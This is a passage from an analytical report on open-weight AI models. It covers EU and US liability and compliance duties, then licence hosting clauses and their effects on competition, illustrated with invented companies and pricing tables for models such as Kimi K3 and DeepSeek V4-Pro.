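A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system that someone else developed. activemind.legal's *Article 25* describes two ways this can happen: the company puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. A third way is to change the system's purpose. If Brask, the furniture company, used a general office assistant to rank job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system without having written any code.

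The builder needs information from the model's developer to meet these duties, so the Act requires the two to agree in writing on what the developer will supply. Most free and open-source components are exempt from this rule, but general-purpose AI models aren't. The July amendment added fines for breaking the rule.

This rule conflicts with how open-weight models spread. Alder doesn't know who has downloaded Heron, and a builder that emails to ask for an agreement may never hear back. It is also hard to reconcile the rule with the open-source exemption. If Heron is under Apache 2.0, Alder doesn't have to prepare information for companies that build on it, but it would have to agree to supply information to any that build a high-risk system. The simplest solution would be for developers to publish a standard agreement with the weights, listing what they will and won't provide. Otherwise a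 builder might reasonably choose a model from a company that will sign an agreement.

### Product liability from 9 December 2026

Regulators enforce the AI Act with fines. People who want compensation for an injury will be able to use the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

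Suppose Rowan, an invented company, sells a household advice app built on Heron. A customer follows the app's advice to mix bleach with an acidic cleaner, and the fumes injure their lungs. Rowan is liable as the manufacturer of the app. If the fault was in Heron, Alder could also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component.

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a student who uploads a fine-tuned model as a hobby isn't liable under it. If Rowan builds the student's model into its app, Rowan, not the student, is liable for the model's defects.

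It is much less clear whether the exclusion protects a company like Alibaba when it releases a small Qwen model under Apache 2.0. The model is free, but Alibaba hopes that some users will become paying customers. The directive treats supply as commercial if it is in exchange for a price or for most uses of personal data, and a plain download involves neither. A court might still find that a company acts commercially when it releases models to support its cloud sales. The exclusion is less likely to cover models with restricted licences, because users can't freely use and share them.

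It is also unclear whether weights are a product at all. The directive's recitals exclude mere information, such as the content of digital files. A developer could argue that a weights file is only data, as some people do in the debate over copyright. That argument might protect Alder, but it wouldn't help Rowan, whose app is plainly software.

Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes a manufacturer. Unlike the AI Act, the directive has no compute threshold for modifiers. The small firm behind Heron-Claims is far below the AI Act's threshold but could still be liable if its fine-tuning made the model give dangerous advice.

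The directive mainly covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data. It would not cover the money a customer loses when Marlow's tool wrongly rejects their insurance claim, so the customer would have to rely on insurance or contract law instead.

The release date also affects which rules apply. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026, eight days before the new EU rules took effect, so the older directive probably governs claims about the original weights. An app built on Ergo and launched in January 2027 falls under the new rules.

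### California and New York

Most governments have left AI developers' safety practices voluntary, but as Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026, a few have begun to require them by law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

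These developers must publish a report when they release a new model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the act doesn't give injured people a new right to sue.

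The act has no exemption for open-source models. Its definition of deploying a model includes making it available to others for modification or copying, so publishing the weights counts as deployment. Its requirements on protecting weights from theft cover only unreleased weights, which makes sense because anyone can download released ones.

Probably few open-weight models have reached 10²⁶ operations. By the rule of thumb, a model the size of Ergo would need about 300 trillion training tokens to reach that level, though computing used in later stages of training would lower that number. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model isn't covered unless it uses that much computing itself. Hosts and companies that build products aren't covered either.

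New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It targets large developers and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. In both states, reporting will be harder for a developer of open weights, because it can't see what people do with the model on their own servers. Anthropic or OpenAI can check its logs after an attack, but Meta might first learn from the news that someone used one of its released models in an attack.

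### "As is"

Under nearly every open-weight licence, the developer provides the model "as is", without any warranty. Meta's Llama 3.2 licence also requires users to cover Meta's costs if a third party sues over how they used the model.

These clauses work best between companies. If Rowan compensates its injured customer and tries to recover the money from Alder, it will probably lose because of the disclaimer. The disclaimer doesn't bind the customer, who never accepted Alder's licence, and the Product Liability Directive doesn't let manufacturers exclude their liability to injured people by contract. The customer may therefore be able to make Alder pay when Rowan can't. A disclaimer also has no effect on a developer's duties under the AI Act, which are owed to the public.

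Customers of closed models often have more protection, because the provider may promise to cover claims over the model's output. Cooley warns that companies running open weights themselves may get no such promise, whether the output infringes copyright or is harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory. Some contractual protection may be available from a hosting provider, which is a good reason to pay for one. But AWS's terms for its hosted AI services make customers responsible for the decisions they base on the output and for complying with laws such as the AI Act.

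According to Cornelißen, Amazon says in its licence for Ergo that it did not intend, design or test Ergo for uses that are high-risk under Article 6 of the AI Act. He concludes that anyone who builds a high-risk system with Ergo carries the risk alone. For consequential decisions in areas such as credit, medicine and employment, the licence also requires human oversight, testing and notices to end users.

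The statement may protect Amazon less than it appears to. Under the amended Act, a provider that has clearly specified that its AI system should not be turned into a high-risk one doesn't have to help a company that does so. But that rule covers finished systems, and Ergo is a model. The rule on written agreements, which does cover models, has no such opt-out. Amazon could reply that it never supplied Ergo for high-risk uses, so it has nothing to agree to. That argument is reasonable but untested, and these rules won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

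Ergo's hosting threshold also disqualifies its licence from the open-source exemption. Amazon must therefore give companies that build on Ergo information about the model's capabilities and limits, including enough to help them comply with the Act. It could partly meet this duty by stating what it hasn't tested, which would still be a useful warning to those companies. A recruitment firm that chose Ergo to screen applicants would have to do all the testing itself, and would look careless in court if it hadn't.

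### Who can supply the documents or withdraw the model?

Suppose that, a year after release, researchers find that Heron gives worse advice to people who write in non-standard English. Marlow needs to know why, and whether to stop using its claims tool, which runs on Heron-Claims. Each party knows about a different part of the chain and can withdraw a different part:

| Party | What it can document | What it can withdraw |
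|---|---|---|
| Alder (developer) | Heron's training, tests and known faults | Its upload and its own API |
| Small firm (modifier) | The letters and settings it used for fine-tuning | Its upload of Heron-Claims |
| Hugging Face (hub) | Which models list Heron as their base | Any copy on its site |
| Tern (host) | Precision, settings and software | Its hosted service |
| Marlow (builder) | How its own tool performs | The claims tool |

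Only Alder can explain how it trained Heron. It owes Marlow that explanation if Heron's licence has a revenue threshold, but not if the licence is permissive and the model has no systemic risk. The EU thus gives companies that build on models a stronger right to information about restricted models than about open-source ones. These companies can complain to the Commission's AI Office if a developer breaks the rules, but a complaint takes time and the developer may be on another continent.

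If Alder has closed down or won't answer, Marlow can still test Heron. Tests can show that Heron treats some customers worse, but they may not reveal which training data caused it.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The provider of a closed model can do this by switching off access. Alder can delete its upload, stop its API and ask Tern to stop hosting, but it can't recall the copies that others have downloaded. Moonshot AI is in a slightly better position with Kimi K3 because its largest hosts have to sign an agreement, so it knows whom to contact.

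National authorities have an easier task because they can act against the product. Ordering Marlow to stop using its claims tool would protect Marlow's customers even if nobody recalled Heron. The order wouldn't protect customers of other companies that use the same model, and an authority might not know which companies those are.

Lawmakers seem to have accepted that an open release can't be undone. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent, including systems that lack reasonable safeguards against it. When people get around those safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures. However, the European Parliament and Council expect only what is reasonable given how the provider released the system, and they mention open-source releases as an example. The developer of a downloadable image model could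 probably comply by publishing a safer version and taking down the old one, even though people who had already downloaded the old one could keep using it.

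## Do limits on commercial use help or harm competition?

Hosting clauses have probably done little harm to competition so far. About as many companies sell access to Kimi K3, whose licence requires larger hosts to negotiate with Moonshot AI, as to DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which anyone may host under the MIT licence. Developers have also gained a few deals from the clauses, though not yet much money. The clauses would do more harm if most of the best models had them, because developers could then raise their competitors' costs.

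### What a host earns and what it keeps

A developer pays once to train a model, however much the model is used. A host has continuing costs for chips and electricity, and charges for each request. When many hosts sell access to the same model, competition pushes their prices down towards the cost of running it. Customers benefit, but those prices leave nothing to pay for the training.

Suppose Halden, the invented cloud group, sells K3 at Moonshot AI's price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. It pays Moonshot AI 30% of its K3 sales, the highest rate reported in Moonshot AI's talks with large clouds. In one month, Halden's customers send 20 billion tokens and get 4 billion back, and Halden spends $70,000 on servers (an invented figure).

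| Halden's price | Sales | Moonshot AI's 30% | Profit with no share to pay | Profit after paying the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as Moonshot AI's | $120,000 | $36,000 | $50,000 | $14,000 |
| 15% lower | $102,000 | $30,600 | $32,000 | $1,400 |
| 40% lower | $72,000 | $21,600 | $2,000 | Loss of $19,600 |

Some hosts do offer these discounts. *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on the price tracker ModelIndex, shows DigitalOcean's price about 15% below Moonshot AI's in early October, and Decart's 40% below.

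Halden can cut its price by only 17% before losing money, but could cut it by 42% if it didn't owe the revenue share. A host breaks even when its price equals its running cost divided by one minus the share, so a 30% share raises the break-even price by 43%.

If the same customers had bought from Moonshot AI directly, and its servers cost as much as Halden's, it would have made $50,000 instead of $36,000. A developer with plenty of chips would therefore rather sell access itself. But Moonshot AI paused new sign-ups in July because it was short of chips, which means that much of the money it gets from hosts is money it couldn't have earned alone.

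A share of hosting revenue covers training costs slowly. If K3 cost $300 million to train, hosts would have to sell $1 billion of access to cover it with a 30% share. Halden would need almost 700 years to sell that much at its current rate.

### The case for restrictions

Before K3, Moonshot AI earned money from its open models only through its own API, and Interconnected points out that other companies collected revenue Moonshot might have had. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) announced in February that Amazon's hosting service would offer Kimi K2.5 and models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Z.ai and Alibaba. K2.5's licence did not entitle Moonshot to any of Amazon's revenue from the model. If the largest clouds could host every release on these terms, developers would have less money to build new models, and hosts might eventually have fewer good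 models to sell.

Large clouds matter so much because K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. The Jerusalem Post's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3 revenue*, a Reuters story from 26 August 2026, reports that analysts expect few customers to run it on their own machines. Most companies that use K3 will pay a host, and many will choose the cloud they already use. Charging only large hosts also keeps K3 free for students and small firms, who might otherwise switch to another model.

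Whether a restricted release helps competition depends on what the developer would have done otherwise. Alibaba had earlier tried keeping its most advanced Qwen model exclusive to its own cloud, so Qwen3.8-Max is a gain even with its conditions, because small hosts can now compete with Alibaba to sell it. Z.ai had released its previous flagships under the MIT licence, so GLM-5.3's clause took away a freedom that hosts had with the earlier models. Kimi K3 is harder to judge. The first generation of Kimi was closed and attracted so little interest that Moonshot AI switched to open weights. If it couldn't charge hosts, the company might have released K3 under the old terms or gone back to a closed model.

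These licences do not require the developer to spend its revenue from hosts on further open releases. Moonshot AI raised more than $2 billion from investors in May and is preparing for a possible stock market listing in Hong Kong, so hosts probably provide much less of its money than investors do. Revenue from hosts may still help indirectly, because investors want to see how the company can earn money from models it gives away.

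The argument for restricting the largest clouds fails when one of them writes the restriction. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for its own open-weight model, Ergo (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). Halden's month of traffic would cost $32,000 at those prices. Under Ergo's hosting threshold, Google and Microsoft would apparently need Amazon's consent to host Ergo and compete on price, even though Amazon can earn a return on its training costs through its own cloud.

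### What happened when database companies did this

Cloud providers had already taken similar advantage of open-source software by offering popular databases as paid services without paying the companies that wrote most of the code. From 2018 on, several of those companies changed their licences.

| Company | Change | Response | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB (database) | 2018: anyone selling the database as a service must publish the code of the whole service | Amazon launched its own database that imitates MongoDB's interface | Kept the licence |
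| Elastic (search engine) | 2021: similar terms, or a licence that bans hosted services | Amazon copied the last open version and developed it as OpenSearch | Added an open-source licence in 2024 |
| HashiCorp (Terraform, which sets up cloud servers) | 2023: no use in products that compete with HashiCorp's | Smaller rivals copied the last open version as OpenTofu | Kept the licence, and IBM bought the company |
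| Redis (fast data store) | 2024: limits on selling it as a service | Amazon, Google, Oracle and others backed a copy called Valkey | Added an open-source licence in 2025 |

A fork is a copy of the software that starts from the last version released under the old licence and that its new owners develop separately. Forks let anyone keep offering the software as a hosted service, and customers often gained. Amazon, for example, priced its hosted version of Valkey, a fork of Redis, at least 20% below its hosted Redis. But forks also split the work, since programmers who might have improved one product now maintain two.

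MongoDB has done best. Its yearly revenue has grown from under $300 million to more than $2 billion, and in 2019 Alibaba's cloud signed a deal to offer the database as an authorised service. But MongoDB already had its own fast-growing hosted service, which probably contributed more to its success than the licence did.

Elastic and Redis returned to open source with the AGPL, a licence that lets cloud providers host the software if they share their changes to it. The providers kept their forks of both products. Elastic's founder said the earlier move away from open source had still worked, because Amazon was by then committed to its own product under its own name and customers no longer confused the two. Redis lost some goodwill while its restrictive licence was in force. Willison (2026), who welcomed the return to open source, had expected to make little use of the database's new features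 because of that licence.

Model developers are in a stronger position than database developers in one way. A cloud provider can still host Kimi K2.5 on its old terms, but it would have to spend heavily on training to turn K2.5 into K3. An old model also goes out of date in months, while a fork of a database stays useful for years.

Model developers have less hold over customers than database companies do. Moving a company's records out of a database is slow and risky, but a model stores no customer data, and many hosts accept requests in the same format. A cloud that dislikes K3's terms can offer DeepSeek instead. Developers that restrict rival products may also drive those rivals to build alternatives, as HashiCorp did when companies whose businesses its new terms threatened forked its software.

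### The case against restrictions

The lowest price Halden can afford to charge rises with the share it pays, but Moonshot AI pays no share on its own sales. If both companies run K3 equally efficiently, Moonshot AI can always undercut Halden. When a powerful supplier undercuts customers that are also its rivals in this way, competition lawyers call it a margin squeeze. In principle, Moonshot AI could negotiate a 30% share, then cut its own price by a quarter. At that price, Halden would lose $7,000 a month and Moonshot AI would still make $20,000.

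Negotiated terms add to the developer's bargaining power. The K3 licence doesn't set a rate, so two hosts may unknowingly pay different rates. According to The Jerusalem Post, the issues Moonshot AI and the clouds still had to settle in August included access to data and how to audit token use. Moonshot AI needs some audit to check its share, but it would also learn how much each competitor sells. An independent auditor that reported only the amount due would solve this.

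Alibaba's "AI Work Assistant" term gives it power over companies that compete with its coding and office tools, even if they don't host anything. Under the term, Alibaba can ask for a high price or take six months to answer a request. Protecting its API from hosts at least relates to the cost of training the model. Protecting Qoder, its coding tool, from rivals has much less to do with that cost, because Alibaba could charge them for the model without holding a veto over their products, and a published price would be fairer.

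Thresholds both help and hurt small hosts. A host with less than $20 million in revenue pays nothing for K3, so it can profitably charge prices at which Halden would lose money. That helps competition, because small hosts need some advantage against companies that buy chips far more cheaply. But the threshold also gives a small host a reason not to grow past it. If all its revenue comes from K3 and Moonshot AI asks for the full 30%, growing from $19.9 million to $20.1 million would cost it about $6 million a year.

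Huxiu compares these licences with the one for Unreal Engine, a toolkit for making video games. A studio owes a royalty only on revenue above the first $1 million, so it faces no sudden cost when it passes that threshold. A hosting clause could work the same way. A licence with no threshold, like that of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, gives small hosts no advantage over large ones and makes them negotiate from the first sale.

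Legal fees also burden small firms more than large ones. If a lawyer takes ten hours to check a custom licence at $400 an hour, a host that wants to offer six models, each with its own licence, pays $24,000, which is a negligible amount for Halden. A host needs a lawyer to review the MIT licence only once, however many models use it.

It is hard to tell how much these limits matter in practice. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named computing costs as a difficulty with open models and 26% named security, privacy or compliance. The survey didn't list licence terms separately, though some respondents may have counted them under compliance. Most of these developers probably never reach a revenue threshold, so the survey is better evidence about people who build with open models than about those who host them.

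### Permissive weights and paid service

DeepSeek and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, have earned money from models under the MIT licence by charging for services around them.

DeepSeek's API prices for V4-Pro have changed a lot since April 2026. Willison recorded the launch price, OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* (2026) shows the discounted price before the August increase, and DeepLearning.AI's newsletter article *deepseek v4 pro gets refreshed* gives the new peak price. On 3 October, ModelIndex's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed exactly half the peak price, presumably the off-peak rate.

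| Period | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, April 2026 | $1.74 | $3.48 |
| Before the August increase | $0.435 | $0.87 |
| Since August, peak hours | $1.32 | $3.96 |
| Since August, other hours | $0.66 | $1.98 |

Mozilla calls DeepSeek's August increase the first list-price rise for an open model, and says output prices rose to 2.3 to 4.6 times their previous level. But the previous prices were exactly a quarter of those at the April launch, so the increase mostly ended a 75% discount. After the increase, peak-hour input cost 24% less than at launch and output 14% more. Outside peak hours, both cost less than at launch.

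The strategy depends on founder Liang Wenfeng being right that other hosts can't match DeepSeek's costs. Huxiu quotes leaked notes in which Liang says the company sets its prices to recover those costs in ten months. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* partly supports his view of other hosts. DeepSeek's API was the cheapest, but by less than 5%, with an average cost per task in Artificial Analysis' index of $1.77, compared with $1.85 at Nebius and $1.86 at Novita. The most expensive of the eight providers cost up to 2.8 times as much as the cheapest.

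Some hosts on ModelIndex list lower prices than DeepSeek for new input, but not for cached input, which is text the model has already processed and can reuse. DeepSeek charges 2 to 4 cents per million cached tokens, while Relace, which has the cheapest new input, charges about 10 cents. An agent that rereads the same files hundreds of times may therefore cost less to run on DeepSeek's own service.

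Seven other companies on the tracker charge DeepSeek's peak price and share none of the revenue with DeepSeek. An MIT licence therefore works best for a developer with unusually low costs or another source of money. DeepSeek has had both low costs and money from the hedge fund that owns it.

Zhipu's revenue in 2025 was 724 million yuan, or about $105 million. Installing models on customers' own systems brought in 534 million yuan, and its cloud API brought in the other 190 million. The API's share of revenue rose from 15.5% to 26.3% in a year. In early 2026 Zhipu raised its API prices by 83%, but use still grew by 400%, bringing the API's annualized revenue to 1.7 billion yuan. Zhipu's managers concluded that a strong enough model gives its developer pricing power by itself.

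These figures show that customers will pay a developer even when they may take the weights and do the work themselves or hire somebody else, but they don't show that the payments cover the cost of training. Zhipu reported in its listing documents that it spent about 1.6 billion yuan on research in the first half of 2025, more than twice its revenue for the whole year. It has since added a hosting clause to GLM-5.3's licence, so it no longer relies entirely on permissive licences.

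### Do the clauses change anything?

Moonshot AI has signed several deals. In July the Chinese IT company Chinasoft disclosed a revenue-sharing agreement to the Hong Kong stock exchange without giving the rate. DigitalOcean's chief executive, Paddy Srinivasan, confirmed a commercial agreement to Reuters and said it included help with running the models efficiently and early access to the next generation. DigitalOcean is therefore buying more than permission to run the models. It still charges about 15% less than Moonshot AI, so the deal leaves room for some price competition.

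Amazon began offering K3 around 21 September. 吕 reported that overseas clouds pay a share of revenue based on how much customers use the model, and that Alibaba's cloud has a similar arrangement. TMTPost's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (roughly, "Amazon adds Kimi K3 as Kimi's revenue sharing with overseas clouds takes effect") calls this a first for a Chinese model company. None of the accounts gives the final rate.

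Amazon's customers got K3 eight weeks after Moonshot AI published the weights, and only about six weeks before its successor's weights came out. The negotiations may not explain the whole delay, because a model that large takes time to set up, but seven hosts were already selling K3 on the day of the release. When models go out of date this quickly, a delay in reaching an agreement can harm customers more than a high price.

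The number of hosts is the best available check on whether the clauses reduce competition. TokenMonopoly's *Best value Kimi K2.6 API providers* compares the monthly cost of 150 million input and 30 million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, released before Moonshot AI added its hosting clause. The table repeats that calculation for K3 and V4-Pro using ModelIndex's prices from early October. It counts each company once, at its lowest price, and leaves out the model's developer.

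| Model | Hosting terms | Other companies selling it | Cheaper than the developer | Same price | Dearer | Largest discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | No agreement needed | 21 | 11 | 7 | 3 | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | Agreement above $20 million | 20 | 12 | 7 | 1 | 46% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (August version) | No agreement needed | 20 | 11 | 7 | 2 | 79% |

(The DeepSeek row uses its peak price. Against its off-peak price, only four companies are cheaper and the largest discount is 58%.)

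The three rows are surprisingly similar. If the clause had driven most hosts away or stopped them from undercutting Moonshot AI, K3's row would look different. Other counts also suggest that most hosts stayed. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 11 providers, more than the eight Artificial Analysis lists for V4-Pro. But its *Kimi K2.5 (Reasoning) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 13 for K2.5, so K3 may have lost a few.

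The clause may have changed which companies host Kimi. Seven companies that sell both K2.6 and V4-Pro, including Cloudflare, Baidu and Novita, weren't on the K3 list in October. Cloudflare and Baidu are far above the threshold, so they may not have wanted to sign. SiliconFlow is also missing, but its 2025 revenue was only about $7.7 million, so the clause probably didn't deter it. K3 is much larger than V4-Pro and needs more expensive servers, which might explain several of the absences. Trackers also miss some hosts, such as Nebius, which sells V4-Pro according to Artificial Analysis but isn't on ModelIndex's list.

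The discounts don't prove that hosts can afford Moonshot AI's share. Some of the cheapest hosts may be below the threshold and owe nothing, and others may be losing money to win customers. A host that ignored the licence would also avoid paying, at least until Moonshot AI noticed.

SiliconFlow is China's largest independent seller of tokens, according to the stock market filing that Huxiu cites. If it is below the $20 million threshold, the clause in China mainly affects the big platforms, such as Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance's Volcano Engine. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because nearly every cloud platform that resells models is above it. The threshold can exempt most independent hosts in China and still cover many in the United States, where large hosts such as Together and Fireworks earn much more than SiliconFlow.

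Revenue from the deals doesn't yet appear in any published accounts. Huxiu concluded in August that the clauses had so far led to negotiations but had not become an important source of income. That may already be changing, since Amazon's deal came later, but outsiders won't know until Moonshot AI publishes accounts for a stock market listing.

Gateways and hubs also earn money from open-weight models without training them. According to Gillin, the payments company Stripe bought the gateway OpenRouter in August for a reported $7.5 billion. K3's hosting clause exempts relaying, so it applies to the hosts OpenRouter sends requests to but not to OpenRouter itself.

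### What competition authorities have said

No competition authority seems to have ruled on a hosting clause, but several have published views on open models. In 2023, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned that a company could use open source to attract customers and gain scale, then close its system once those customers depended on it. In 2024, FTC staff wrote more positively about open weights, which they thought could lower costs and encourage innovation.

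France's competition authority took a similar position in June 2024. It said open models could lower barriers for new companies, but warned that conditions on access and reuse could lock users in. A month later, the European Commission and the British and American authorities issued a joint statement calling for fair dealing, interoperability and choice in AI. Under the British authority's own principles, a company can break fair dealing by favouring its own products, which is close to the complaint about Alibaba's AI Work Assistant term.

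These principles don't make the clauses illegal. Competition law generally leaves a company free to choose its customers and prices unless it has a dominant position or agrees with others to restrict competition. Moonshot AI and Alibaba would be hard to call dominant, because a host that rejects their terms can offer DeepSeek's model the same day. American law also gives rivals less protection than European law when a supplier's prices leave them little profit. In 2009 the US Supreme Court held that a company with no duty to supply its rivals doesn't break the law just by leaving them a thin margin.

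Clauses limiting commercial use are more of a concern when several developers adopt them, even without an agreement between them. Moonshot AI's clause came first, and Alibaba and Z.ai soon used similar wording. If the remaining strong models with permissive licenses disappeared, a company that hosts models would have to negotiate with a competitor for almost everything it sells. Competition authorities would also want to know whether the developers had discussed their terms with each other, and there is no public sign that they have.

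Hosting clauses deserve the most scrutiny when a large cloud provider writes them. In July 2025 the British authority's inquiry found that competition in cloud services was not working well and recommended considering special rules for Amazon and Microsoft. Ergo is only one of many models and isn't the best, so its licence can't do much harm now. But if Amazon had a model that business customers couldn't do without, the same licence would let it stop other large clouds from selling that model, and customers might have to move to Amazon to use it.
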